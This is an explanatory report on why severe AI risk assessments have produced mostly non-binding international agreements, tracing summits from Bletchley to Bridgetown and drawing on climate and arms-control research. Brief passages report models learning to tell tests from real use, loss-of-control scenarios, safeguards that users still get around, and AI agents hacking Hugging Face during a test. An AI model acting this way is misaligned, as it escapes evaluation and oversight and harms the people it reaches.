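# International AI safety agreements: why severe risk assessments lead to modest commitments

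## What counts as an alarming assessment, a modest measure and a gap between them?

International AI safety agreements are the declarations, pledges, dialogues and treaties through which states try to manage the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence together. Expert groups with a mandate from governments also publish assessments of what AI systems could do, and some of these are grave. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI centrally warned in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. So far, governments have jointly accepted mostly statements, meetings and voluntary steps.

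Similar mismatches have occurred in climate policy, fisheries and arms control, and scholars of those fields have developed most of the vocabulary for describing them. The vocabulary matters because "the warning was severe and the response was weak" can mean several different things, some of which are no cause for complaint.

### What assessment bodies do

An assessment body is a group of experts that governments ask to report on what is known about a risk. The best-known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988 and which had 195 member countries when Hicks and Ward (2013) described it. The IPCC reviews existing research rather than doing its own. *Policy directed by science* explains that IPCC authors go through the thousands of climate papers published each year, establish what is and is not known, and point out where scientists disagree.

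Governments commonly tell expert assessment bodies to inform policy without prescribing it. The IPCC (2010) gave its goal as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" information. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN's AI panel, uses almost the same words for the annual report it requires from the panel's 40 members. It also excludes military AI from the panel's remit. Experts under such a mandate may describe the likely results of each course of action and lay out options, but may not tell governments which to choose, a role some IPCC authors compare to that of mapmakers.

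The IPCC avoids prescribing policy partly because science cannot settle how much a society should give up to avoid a harm. Another part of the reason is probably political. According to an IPCC self-description that Mahony examines in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, governments acknowledge the authority of the science in the IPCC's reports by endorsing them. A government that dislikes emission limits can endorse a report much more comfortably if it does not demand them. But it is hard to keep assessment separate from prescription. *Political Context*, by Lidskog and Sundqvist, describes the IPCC as a strong scientific voice for the necessity of climate policy that stops short of firm political advice, yet saying that policy is necessary already goes a fair way towards prescribing it.

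An assessment is alarming if it describes a very severe possible outcome, regardless of how likely the outcome is or how sure the experts are of their estimate of that likelihood.

### A ladder of agreed measures

An agreed measure is anything that states jointly accept. These measures can be ranked from least to most constraining.

1. **Declaration.** States set out shared principles or concerns. In 1992 governments issued a text on the world's forests whose official title opens with the words "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles", one of the examples in Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*.
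2. **Voluntary pledge.** States or their agencies say that they will do some definite thing, without a legal duty to do it. The Basel Accord of 1988 set standards for the capital that banks must hold, and the committee of regulators behind it says outright that its conclusions have no legal force.
3. **Reporting channel.** States arrange to inform one another. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the "Hot Line" Agreement in June 1963 to give their leaders a direct link in a crisis. Neither side gave up a weapon.
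4. **Binding treaty without checks.** Binding means that the text creates obligations under international law, whether or not anyone enforces them. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s capped the size of warships but provided for no inspections. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, recount what followed: two American aircraft carriers came out at close to 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.
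5. **Binding treaty with verification and penalties.** Verification is the means by which states check that others keep an agreement. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. They then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see. Ports could turn away or detain a ship that lacked the certificate, at a cost to the owner of some $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect.

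Some agreements fit more than one rung. The UN climate convention of 1992 is a binding treaty whose main duties are reporting and review, so it belongs partly on the third rung and partly on the fourth. *The Concept of Legalization*, by Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, breaks legal commitment into obligation, precision and delegation (handing some authority to a third party), and an agreement can be strong in one and weak in another.

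A more serious limit of the ladder is that a measure's position on it is a poor guide to how much anyone's behaviour changes. Raustiala points out that some agreements require demanding policy changes while others ratify the status quo, and that this varies independently of legal form. A measure can therefore be modest because it isn't binding or because it only requires what the parties were already doing.

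### Depth, participation and compliance

The second kind of modesty is a lack of depth. An agreement's depth is how much it changes what states do, compared with what they would have done without it. Participation is how many states join, and which ones. Compliance is whether members do what the text requires.

Compliance is the easiest of these to observe, but it can be badly misleading. By the mid-1990s, some political scientists and international lawyers, whom Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, had noticed that states comply with most of their treaties and are hardly ever punished when they don't. They concluded that enforcement matters little and that treaties need better management, meaning clearer rules, technical help and more openness.

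A high rate of compliance with treaties cannot by itself show whether states keep their word without enforcement or only sign what they can keep without effort. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with a story about a school board member who favours cutting the music budget. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She counts about equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras choose their pieces, and one that barely rehearses will play Haydn rather than the more difficult Mahler. States likewise choose which treaties to sign.

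To show why deep agreements should need more enforcement, Downs and colleagues modeled two states that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. Both gain from a mutual cut, but each can temporarily gain more by cheating while the other complies. The deterrent is that the other state will punish cheating by returning to high tariffs. If each state values next period's gains at 95 percent of this period's, a two-period punishment is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Longer punishments support deeper cuts, but even a permanent one cannot support a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the argument rests on the temptation to cheat growing faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts deepen.

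The historical evidence that Downs and colleagues present fits their model fairly well. SALT II, a US–Soviet arms treaty of the 1970s, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, which matched what both sides were planning. Trade rules became stricter in the 1990s, just as the new World Trade Organization made retaliation against violators nearly automatic. The START agreement at the end of the Cold War fits less well, because it cut strategic missiles and bombers by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say how many weapons it would have built without the agreement. They may be right, but the same uncertainty applies to any claim about a treaty's depth, including theirs, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the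 treaty.

*How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* (Meyer, 2014) gives a clear example of compliance without depth. The Kyoto Protocol measured cuts in greenhouse gases against 1990 levels, and the Soviet Union broke up the following year. Russia's economy then collapsed, so by the time Russia ratified the protocol, its emissions had already fallen sharply for reasons unrelated to climate policy.

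Meyer's main point, however, is that a treaty can have a real effect even when compliance is low. A government may join a human rights treaty that it cannot yet honour in order to put pressure on its successors, and its practices may improve for years while it remains in breach. He offers this mostly as a possibility, though he cites research by the political scientist Beth Simmons, who found that ratification can improve practices where independent courts and organized citizens take up the cause.

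If a treaty must suit everyone, its terms may be limited to what the least willing member accepts. Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group could set deeper commitments by leaving out the states most likely to break them, but they say they do not know whether states must trade depth for breadth. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested for this trade-off in more than 200 global environmental treaties. Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer members, as the trade-off predicts. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference to membership, and treaties that offered financial or technical help had more members. Bernauer and colleagues caution that the hardest problems may never produce a treaty and so never enter the data.

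A shallow agreement can be better than a deep one. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, broad, shallow and short-lived agreements produce more welfare than narrow, deep and long-lived ones, and leave no country worse off.

### Three yardsticks for the gap

The gap is the difference between the action a severe assessment would seem to call for and the measure states agree to. Judging its size requires a standard, and at least three are available.

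One standard for judging whether a measure is modest is what experts recommend. Newspapers and campaigners usually have this standard in mind. But if an assessment body isn't allowed to recommend policy, there is no official recommendation to compare the measure with. The analyst has to take one from elsewhere, such as from individual scientists speaking for themselves, and the gap depends on which recommendation the analyst chooses.

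Another is what would serve all states jointly, given the total harms and costs of prevention across every country. Researchers call this the collective optimum.

The last standard is what states would have done anyway. A small gap is a good sign under the other two standards, but here it means the treaty has achieved almost nothing. When Downs and colleagues apply the term "depth", they mean a treaty's distance from this standard. They also define depth more theoretically, as the share of the possible joint benefits that an agreement captures, which also depends on the collective optimum.

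An invented case shows how far the verdicts can differ. Ten states share a small sea and dump 100 tonnes of a solvent into it each year. Marine biologists advise that the fish are safe only if dumping falls to 20 tonnes. An economist finds that the combined cost of treatment plants and lost fishing across all ten states is lowest at 55 tonnes. A cheaper substitute coming onto the market would cut dumping to 62 tonnes without a treaty. The states sign a treaty that caps dumping at 60 tonnes, and each keeps to its share.

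The treaty's 40-tonne cut is half of what the biologists consider necessary, but only 5 tonnes off the economist's ideal. It is 2 tonnes more than would have been cut anyway. The treaty falls short of the biologists' 80-tonne target even though compliance is perfect and nobody in the example has made a mistake.

Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (2003), discuss a formula that joins the second and third yardsticks in one score. It divides the improvement that an agreement brought about by the improvement that was possible:

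score = (actual result − result without the agreement) ÷ (collective optimum − result without the agreement)

A score of 0 means that the agreement changed nothing, and 1 means that it achieved everything worth achieving. The solvent treaty prevented 2 tonnes of dumping out of a worthwhile 7, which gives about 0.29. Without the cheap substitute, dumping would have stayed at 100 tonnes if there were no treaty, and the same treaty with the same behaviour would score 40 out of 45, or about 0.89. *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Helm and Sprinz, 2000) applied this approach to two European treaties on cross-border air pollution and found that both had done some good but fell well short of the optimum, so the yardsticks give different results in real cases too.

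Both of the formula's reference points are hard to determine. Oran Young, a political scientist whose objections Hovi and colleagues set out, argues that people will always dispute what is "optimal". The target could be the point where one more tonne of abatement costs as much as it saves, or a critical threshold beyond which damage turns sudden or catastrophic. He adds that game theory, which some researchers use to estimate what states would have done without an agreement, often yields several possible outcomes and no way to choose between them. Hovi and colleagues concede this point about game theory but defend the approach as workable in practice.

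### Why a gap is not proof of failure

Even if everyone measured the gap in the same way, it would not show that governments had failed, because severity is only one part of an assessment. Suppose experts describe a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion, and their estimates of its probability range from one in a thousand to one in ten. The expected loss is then between $1 billion and $100 billion. A treaty that costs $20 billion and removes the danger would be worth the money at the high end of that range but not at the low end. A government that spends a small sum on monitoring and a reporting channel while it waits for the range to narrow is not obviously foolish, though it will look foolish to people who see only the $1,000 billion figure.

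This defence works only if better evidence arrives before the harm does. The UN's AI panel thinks it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. If the harm is irreversible, a government also has reason to pay more than the expected loss as insurance. Low confidence can therefore justify a cheap first step, but not delay. A government that uses this defence should be able to say what it is doing to learn more and what finding would change its mind.

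## What have AI risk assessments warned of, and what have states agreed?

Governments have commissioned expert assessments to learn more about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The UN's 40-member panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. States also met in these years at four AI summits, a UN dialogue in Geneva and a special summit in Barbados.

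The table lists the warnings and measures in date order. Each measure's rung is its place on the ladder from declaration (1) to binding treaty with verification and penalties (5).

| Date | Warning | Measure | Binding? | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | None yet; the summit commissioned one | Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU | No (rung 1) | States without an invitation; the US and China signed |
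| May 2024 | Interim report by Bengio's group | Seoul ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU | No (rung 1) | China |
| Aug 2024 | | EU AI Act takes effect | Yes (rung 5) | States outside the EU |
| Sept 2024 | | Council of Europe convention opens for signature | Yes, for states that ratify (rungs 3 and 4) | China, India, Russia |
| Jan–Feb 2025 | International AI Safety Report 2025 | Paris summit statement, about 60 countries | No (rung 1) | US, UK |
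| Aug 2025 | | UN resolution creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | No (near rung 3) | None; it passed by consensus |
| Feb 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 | New Delhi declaration, 86 countries | No (rung 1) | More than half of UN members; the US and China signed |
| July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report | Geneva Global Dialogue, co-chairs' summary | No (below rung 1) | Nobody had to sign |
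| Sept 2026 | UN panel warns that safeguards are "unravelling" | Finnish-Norwegian call for control of frontier AI, 22 countries, later 32 | No (rung 1) | About 160 UN members |
| Nov 2026 | | Bridgetown call for talks on a risk framework | No (below rung 1) | No sign of commitments from the US or China |
| Nov 2026 | | UN Second Committee draft on AI governance, 79 in favour | No (rung 1) | 57 voted against, including the US and UK |

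### The International AI Safety Reports

Ninety-six experts worked on the 2025 edition, with advice from representatives of 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning harms from the wide adoption of AI, such as job losses. The evidence was very uneven. Scams, fake intimate images and biased decisions were already happening. The experts had test results showing AI's growing capability in cyber attacks and biological weapons, but they knew much less about how far this would lead to attacks, since an attacker also needs materials, skill and money.

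Loss of control was the gravest of the risks and also the least certain. The experts used the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. They broadly agreed that the systems of early 2025 were not capable enough for this, but disagreed about the following years. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. They gave no agreed probability, so governments could not use their assessment to weight the size of the harm by its likelihood.

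The 2026 edition, to which more than 100 experts contributed, included several more worrying findings. In 2025 some developers had released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, though this is far from showing that a novice could succeed. Models had also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. The experts still judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they saw early signs of the relevant behaviour.

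The two editions are fairly consistent on safeguards. In 2025 the experts knew of no method that reliably prevented even plainly unsafe outputs. A year later they found that safeguards were harder to get around but that users still managed it fairly often, and that developers did better by layering several imperfect defences than by relying on any one. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most of these frameworks were voluntary.

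Both editions cover more than AI's dangers. The first mentions gains in education, medicine and scientific research. The second estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but that in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI. Governments in those regions have reason to worry about missing the benefits as well as suffering the harms, and this has shaped what they ask for in negotiations.

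### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summit, in November 2023, came before any of these assessments. The United Kingdom invited 27 other countries, including the United States and China, to Bletchley Park. All 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models had the potential to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Later summits have issued hardly any stronger warnings. The signatories agreed to study the risks, cooperate and meet again, and the summit commissioned the report that Bengio later led.

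At Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further and said they would work out which levels of risk from a frontier model would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish such limits for their own models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. This pledge is the nearest that any of the four summits came to a restriction on development. But it is a voluntary company pledge, so it sits on the second rung, and each company sets its own limits.

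France called its February 2025 meeting an "action" summit and gave much of the agenda to investment and access. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A government can therefore refuse to sign because it thinks a text is too demanding or because it thinks the text is too weak.

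The New Delhi summit of February 2026 again included both the United States and China, along with 84 other countries. Their declaration contained no concrete commitments and referred to voluntary initiatives instead.

The two texts that concentrate on severe risks have about 30 signatories each, while the two that mainly cover access, inclusion and benefits have about 60 and 86. The gap exists partly because Bletchley and Seoul were small, invitation-only meetings, so it is not clear evidence of a trade-off between depth and participation. None of the texts was deep either, since a state could sign all four without changing its AI policy.

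Governments had little time to respond to the assessments in the summit texts. The 2025 report appeared on 29 January and the Paris summit opened on 10 February, while the 2026 report appeared less than two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Diplomats take months to negotiate a declaration, so a weak one issued two weeks after a grave report does not show that governments considered the report and decided to do little. The longer record is better evidence of their response. Nearly two years after the first full report, none of these meetings has produced a binding limit on AI development.

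### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The United States and China began by supporting each other's non-binding AI resolutions at the UN. According to Euronews' *UN adopts Chinese resolution for equal AI opportunities* (2024), 123 countries including China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and a few months later the United States supported a Chinese one urging rich countries to close the AI gap with poorer ones.

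This agreement still held in August 2025, when the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the UN record of the meeting, the EU's speaker welcomed the consensus behind them. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and for China, said their flexibility in the negotiations did not mean they had given up their demand for help in building AI capacity. The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly voted on the panel's members. AP (2026) reported that 117 states voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with the majority. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

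The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers much more ground than Bengio's group. Its preliminary findings cover seven areas, including health and agriculture, the economy, human rights, and the safety of children, along with security and the reliability of AI systems. It reports on opportunities as well as risks. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. This is a comparison of two speeds, and it doesn't forecast any particular disaster or indicate how likely a catastrophe is.

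Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that a later paper by the panel stresses the value of testing AI models in local languages, a narrower point that is easier to act on. It also reports that panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. If that is so, a country that relies on English-language tests done elsewhere may know rather little about the system its citizens are using.

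The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after the preliminary report came out. It ended with a co-chairs' summary, which is weaker than a declaration because it records what the chairs heard and no government has to endorse it. The meeting did broaden participation, though. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part had never been in an AI debate before. The panel's next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, so the panel and the dialogue together work somewhat like a reporting channel, although no state has to report anything through it.

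### The Finnish-Norwegian call and the Bridgetown summit

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough for a real loss of control. That summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. The hack gave governments a concrete case to discuss, but it does not refute the report's judgment, because people regained control.

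The UN panel responded on Monday 21 September, at the opening of the General Assembly's high-level week, by warning that safeguards were "unravelling". *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes what followed. That same day, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. On Tuesday, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On Wednesday, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council.

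The declaration, "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", kept gaining support. By late November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, quoted in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. It is still only a declaration, which commits governments to a principle but does not specify what anyone must do to a company whose models escape control.

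Campaigners and AI executives asked governments for very different things. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI. He wants every country to license AI development, halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from the market. He also wants companies to be liable for serious harm and their executives to be criminally liable. By that standard, states have done almost nothing. The three executives asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. None of these measures would stop a company from building a model, so it is less surprising that the plans the UN put forward two months later come quite close to them.

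Guterres presented those plans on 23 November in Bridgetown, at a Special Summit on AI Safety that the UN held with Barbados. He asked member states to begin talks on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted states to develop it within a year and to put independent oversight in place. The framework would combine safety tests, standards and transparency rules. Independent evaluators would examine advanced models, and countries would tell one another about serious incidents and near misses. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that in his opening speech he asked for comparable assessments and common terms, so that national approaches fit together. He does not want a single global model of regulation.

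Even if states accept all of this, the result will be modest in form. Gill said before the summit that the framework is neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that it gives countries a structure for building their own safety arrangements. For now it is a proposal to hold talks, and if it comes about it would probably sit on the second or third rung. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. Berliner Zeitung calls the closing document a political appeal with no firm funding and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The two governments have dealt with each other separately and set up an AI hotline.

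Much of the summit concerned countries that have no frontier AI companies and no realistic way to regulate them. Gill cited figures from the *World Development Report 2026* that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that her government needs an off switch for the AI systems it buys. Participants proposed shared regional pools of computer chips. Guterres has suggested a fund to build AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the closing document names no donors.

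Emmanuel Macron made the most forceful proposal, speaking by video about the Paris Call for AI Security. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed this French initiative by then. Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in a market. This is so far only his suggestion, but it would attach a penalty to a voluntary text, and governments could impose that penalty at home without waiting for a treaty.

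Military AI was not on the agenda at Bridgetown. Guterres repeated there that he wants a ban on autonomous weapons, but states negotiate on those weapons in a separate forum, which had just extended its talks to 2028.

### The Second Committee vote

The day after Bridgetown, a UN vote split states over AI more openly than anything before it. The vote took place in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every member state. Russia had proposed the draft resolution with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. According to its title, the resolution supports the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), citing Russia's mission to the UN, reports that the committee approved it on 24 November.

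The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. Russian media counted 42 abstentions, but the UN's own press release lists 47, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The higher figure is more plausible because it brings the total to 183 delegations, the same number that voted on a text about sand and dust storms in the same round.

The draft has 13 points and is mildly worded. It affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI and calls for respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), an article from Russian state media, describes the draft more sharply, as opposing the monopolization of AI by a few countries and corporations and favouring wider access for developing nations. Brazil, India and China were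 among those who voted for the draft.

The opponents mostly objected to how the text was produced and to what it might prejudge. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions began there. The United Kingdom pointed to the lack of consensus, and Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative, dismissed all of these objections as a pretext for delay. He may be right about some of the 57 states, but the vote doesn't show which states take AI risk seriously. Norway voted against the draft two months after leading the call for control of frontier models, and the draft contains no safety rule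 that a state could have been trying to avoid.

Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the 2027 dialogue.

The draft goes next to the General Assembly plenary, which was due to consider it in December. No plenary vote had been reported by 4 December. Approval would not make the draft binding, since Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

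### The binding exceptions

States have also agreed to two binding instruments on AI, and both are older than the warnings of 2025 and 2026.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention comes into force once five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people harmed by an AI system can seek a remedy. They must also assess risks and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, though each government decides that for itself.

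The convention's gaps are in the areas where the assessments warn of the gravest risks. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes most research and development. Each party may either apply the convention's rules directly to private companies, which build nearly all frontier models, or take other measures to the same end. Parties report to one another at a regular conference, and nobody can fine them. The convention therefore belongs partly on the third rung and partly on the fourth, much like the UN climate convention.

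The EU AI Act is far stronger and is the only measure in the table to reach the top rung. This law binds companies directly, including foreign ones that sell in the EU. It bans a few uses and sets requirements for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test for systemic risks, reduce them, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

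The Act exempts military and national security uses and, generally, research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The second exemption could matter a great deal, because the agents that hacked Hugging Face were in a test at the time.

The Act may also be weak evidence of what states in general can agree. The EU's 27 members already shared a parliament, a court and a body of officials to enforce their laws, and they could adopt the Act by majority vote. No global forum on AI has any of these. The Act does put some pressure on companies elsewhere, because any developer that wants European customers has to comply. But a state can still let its own companies move faster if they stay out of the European market.

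## Who decides what an international assessment says?

Governments help shape the expert warnings they respond to. They can choose the questions, nominate the experts and, under the strictest procedure, approve each sentence of the summary. A mild summary may therefore reflect mild evidence or the wishes of the governments that edited it, and readers can't tell which from the final text alone. Toning down a warning narrows the gap between warning and response without making anyone safer.

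### How the IPCC produces its summary

The IPCC gives governments a say at almost every stage. Under the rules in IPCC (2013), a report on one part of climate science goes through roughly these steps:

1. A scoping meeting drafts an outline. Government representatives then decide whether to commission the report, and agree on its scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. An elected bureau picks the authors, aiming for a range of views and regions.
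3. The authors write a first draft, mainly from published research, and other experts review it.
4. Governments and experts review a second draft over at least eight weeks. Each government sends one combined set of comments.
5. Meanwhile the co-chairs and a small team of authors draft a Summary for Policymakers of about 30 pages. Governments comment on it in writing, and the team revises it.
6. Delegates meet to approve the summary line by line. They then accept the full report without going through its text in the same way.

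*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes the last step, a session that normally lasts about five days. The text appears on a screen, the authors explain the science behind it, and delegates propose changes. When they can't agree, a few of them look for a wording in a small group or "huddle", as Third World Network reported from the 2018 session on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming. In 2023 delegates were still working at 2 a.m. on the Thursday, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023), which reports on these meetings.

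The report's authors judge whether each proposed change to the summary fits the underlying chapters, so a delegate cannot simply insert a claim that the chapters contradict. IPCC (2024) argues that this scrutiny makes the summary clearer and more direct, but Hughes finds that sentences still sometimes become vaguer or disappear. Authors have a weaker case for objecting when a delegate wants to leave out a true sentence than when a delegate wants to add a false one.

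The chapters keep much of what the summary loses, but few people read them. Hai (2025) notes in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* that the press and climate agreements typically draw on the summaries.

Governments also control when a report appears. At the end of 2025, they still could not agree on a timetable for the next set of reports. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that many wanted the main reports finished in time to inform the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to study the drafts.

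Every member government formally has an equal voice, but some come much better prepared, and a delegation without technical advice can do little more than make general remarks. By Hughes's count, fourteen countries supplied 60 percent of the people who drafted the summaries in the last two rounds of reports, and the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplied 34 percent. She also cites an IPCC survey in which nearly a third of the developing and transition countries that replied had not reviewed any of the reports from two earlier rounds. Only 19 such countries replied, and she thinks the true share that carried out reviews is probably far lower than the survey suggests.

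### What governments argue about

In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over the UN climate talks, said there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels. A spokesperson later said it was just quoting the science. According to Hai, this was possible because fossil fuel producers had succeeded in removing references to a phase-out while governments were approving the latest IPCC report on cutting emissions. China had proposed softer wording, and Saudi Arabia and India had wanted the phrase deleted. The United Arab Emirates then used the omission as an argument against the demand.

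To find out how typical this is, Hai collected 574 statements from six IPCC summaries in the last two rounds of reports. He used the Earth Negotiations Bulletin to record which of 86 countries had asked to change each statement and which had defended the draft. He then used these records to place the countries on a single scale and measure how often each pair agreed.

He expected to find two kinds of conflict. Large emitters would prefer weaker scientific conclusions, because these imply smaller emissions cuts, which would set them against vulnerable countries that emit little. But large emitters would also argue among themselves over who has to make the cuts, with older industrial powers such as the United States on one side and newer ones such as China and India on the other.

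Hai also expected the dominant conflict to depend on how certain the science is. When a finding is uncertain, large emitters can set aside their quarrel and jointly stress the doubt, which annoys vulnerable countries. They cannot do this with a firm finding, so they argue with each other about who is to blame.

Hai describes his results as mixed. He measured the dispute over burden-sharing by how countries vote in the UN General Assembly, which reflects their attitude to the US-led international order. These voting positions explained 48 percent of the variation in countries' places on his scale, while total emissions explained 13 percent. Pairs of countries that vote differently at the UN also disagreed more about climate science. This effect was more than a third smaller for the least certain statements than for the most certain, which fits his idea that uncertainty reduces conflict among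 large emitters. But he found no sign that uncertainty increases conflict between large and small emitters.

The calming effect is modest. Hai illustrates its size with the United States and Saudi Arabia, which agreed on 14 of the 574 statements and disagreed on 22. His largest estimate, which has a wide margin of error, would amount to about two fewer disagreements between them.

Hai's data may also understate the conflict between large emitters and vulnerable states. Small delegations seldom speak, so the model places them near the middle of the scale even if their views are strong. The Bulletin sometimes lists a few countries "and others", and Hai could count only the countries listed.

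Hughes reproduces some of the comments that governments sent on a 2014 summary, which show them arguing over blame. In one comment, a government called it "biased" to say that developed countries bear much of the responsibility for climate change, on the grounds that developing countries had produced 48 percent of emissions since 1850. In another, a government asked for the deletion of a phrase about how rapidly developing countries' emissions had grown. Neither edit would have made climate change look less dangerous.

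AI science is much less settled than climate science, so if Hai's pattern carries over, the United States and China might agree fairly easily on an AI summary that stresses doubt. This is speculative, and such a summary would not necessarily be good. Hai warns that a weak report can attract many countries to an agreement that is itself too weak.

### Does government approval make warnings too mild?

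Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues report this charge in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024). They see a particular risk that findings will be watered down for political reasons when experts must estimate how likely uncertain future outcomes are.

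There is some evidence that governments try to weaken assessments. In 1990, according to Hughes, the American delegation wanted the first IPCC report to stress uncertainty, and the Soviet delegation wanted it to highlight possible benefits to farming. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* describes how the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, among others, weakened the message of the IPCC's 2023 summary.

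The same procedure has nevertheless produced increasingly firm statements about the cause of warming. Hai shows that the IPCC's summaries treated human influence on the climate as uncertain in 1990 and as "unequivocal" by 2021. Governments that want strong language also take part and can defend the authors' draft. When India and Saudi Arabia tried to change one statement in 2014, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Canada and Ireland opposed them.

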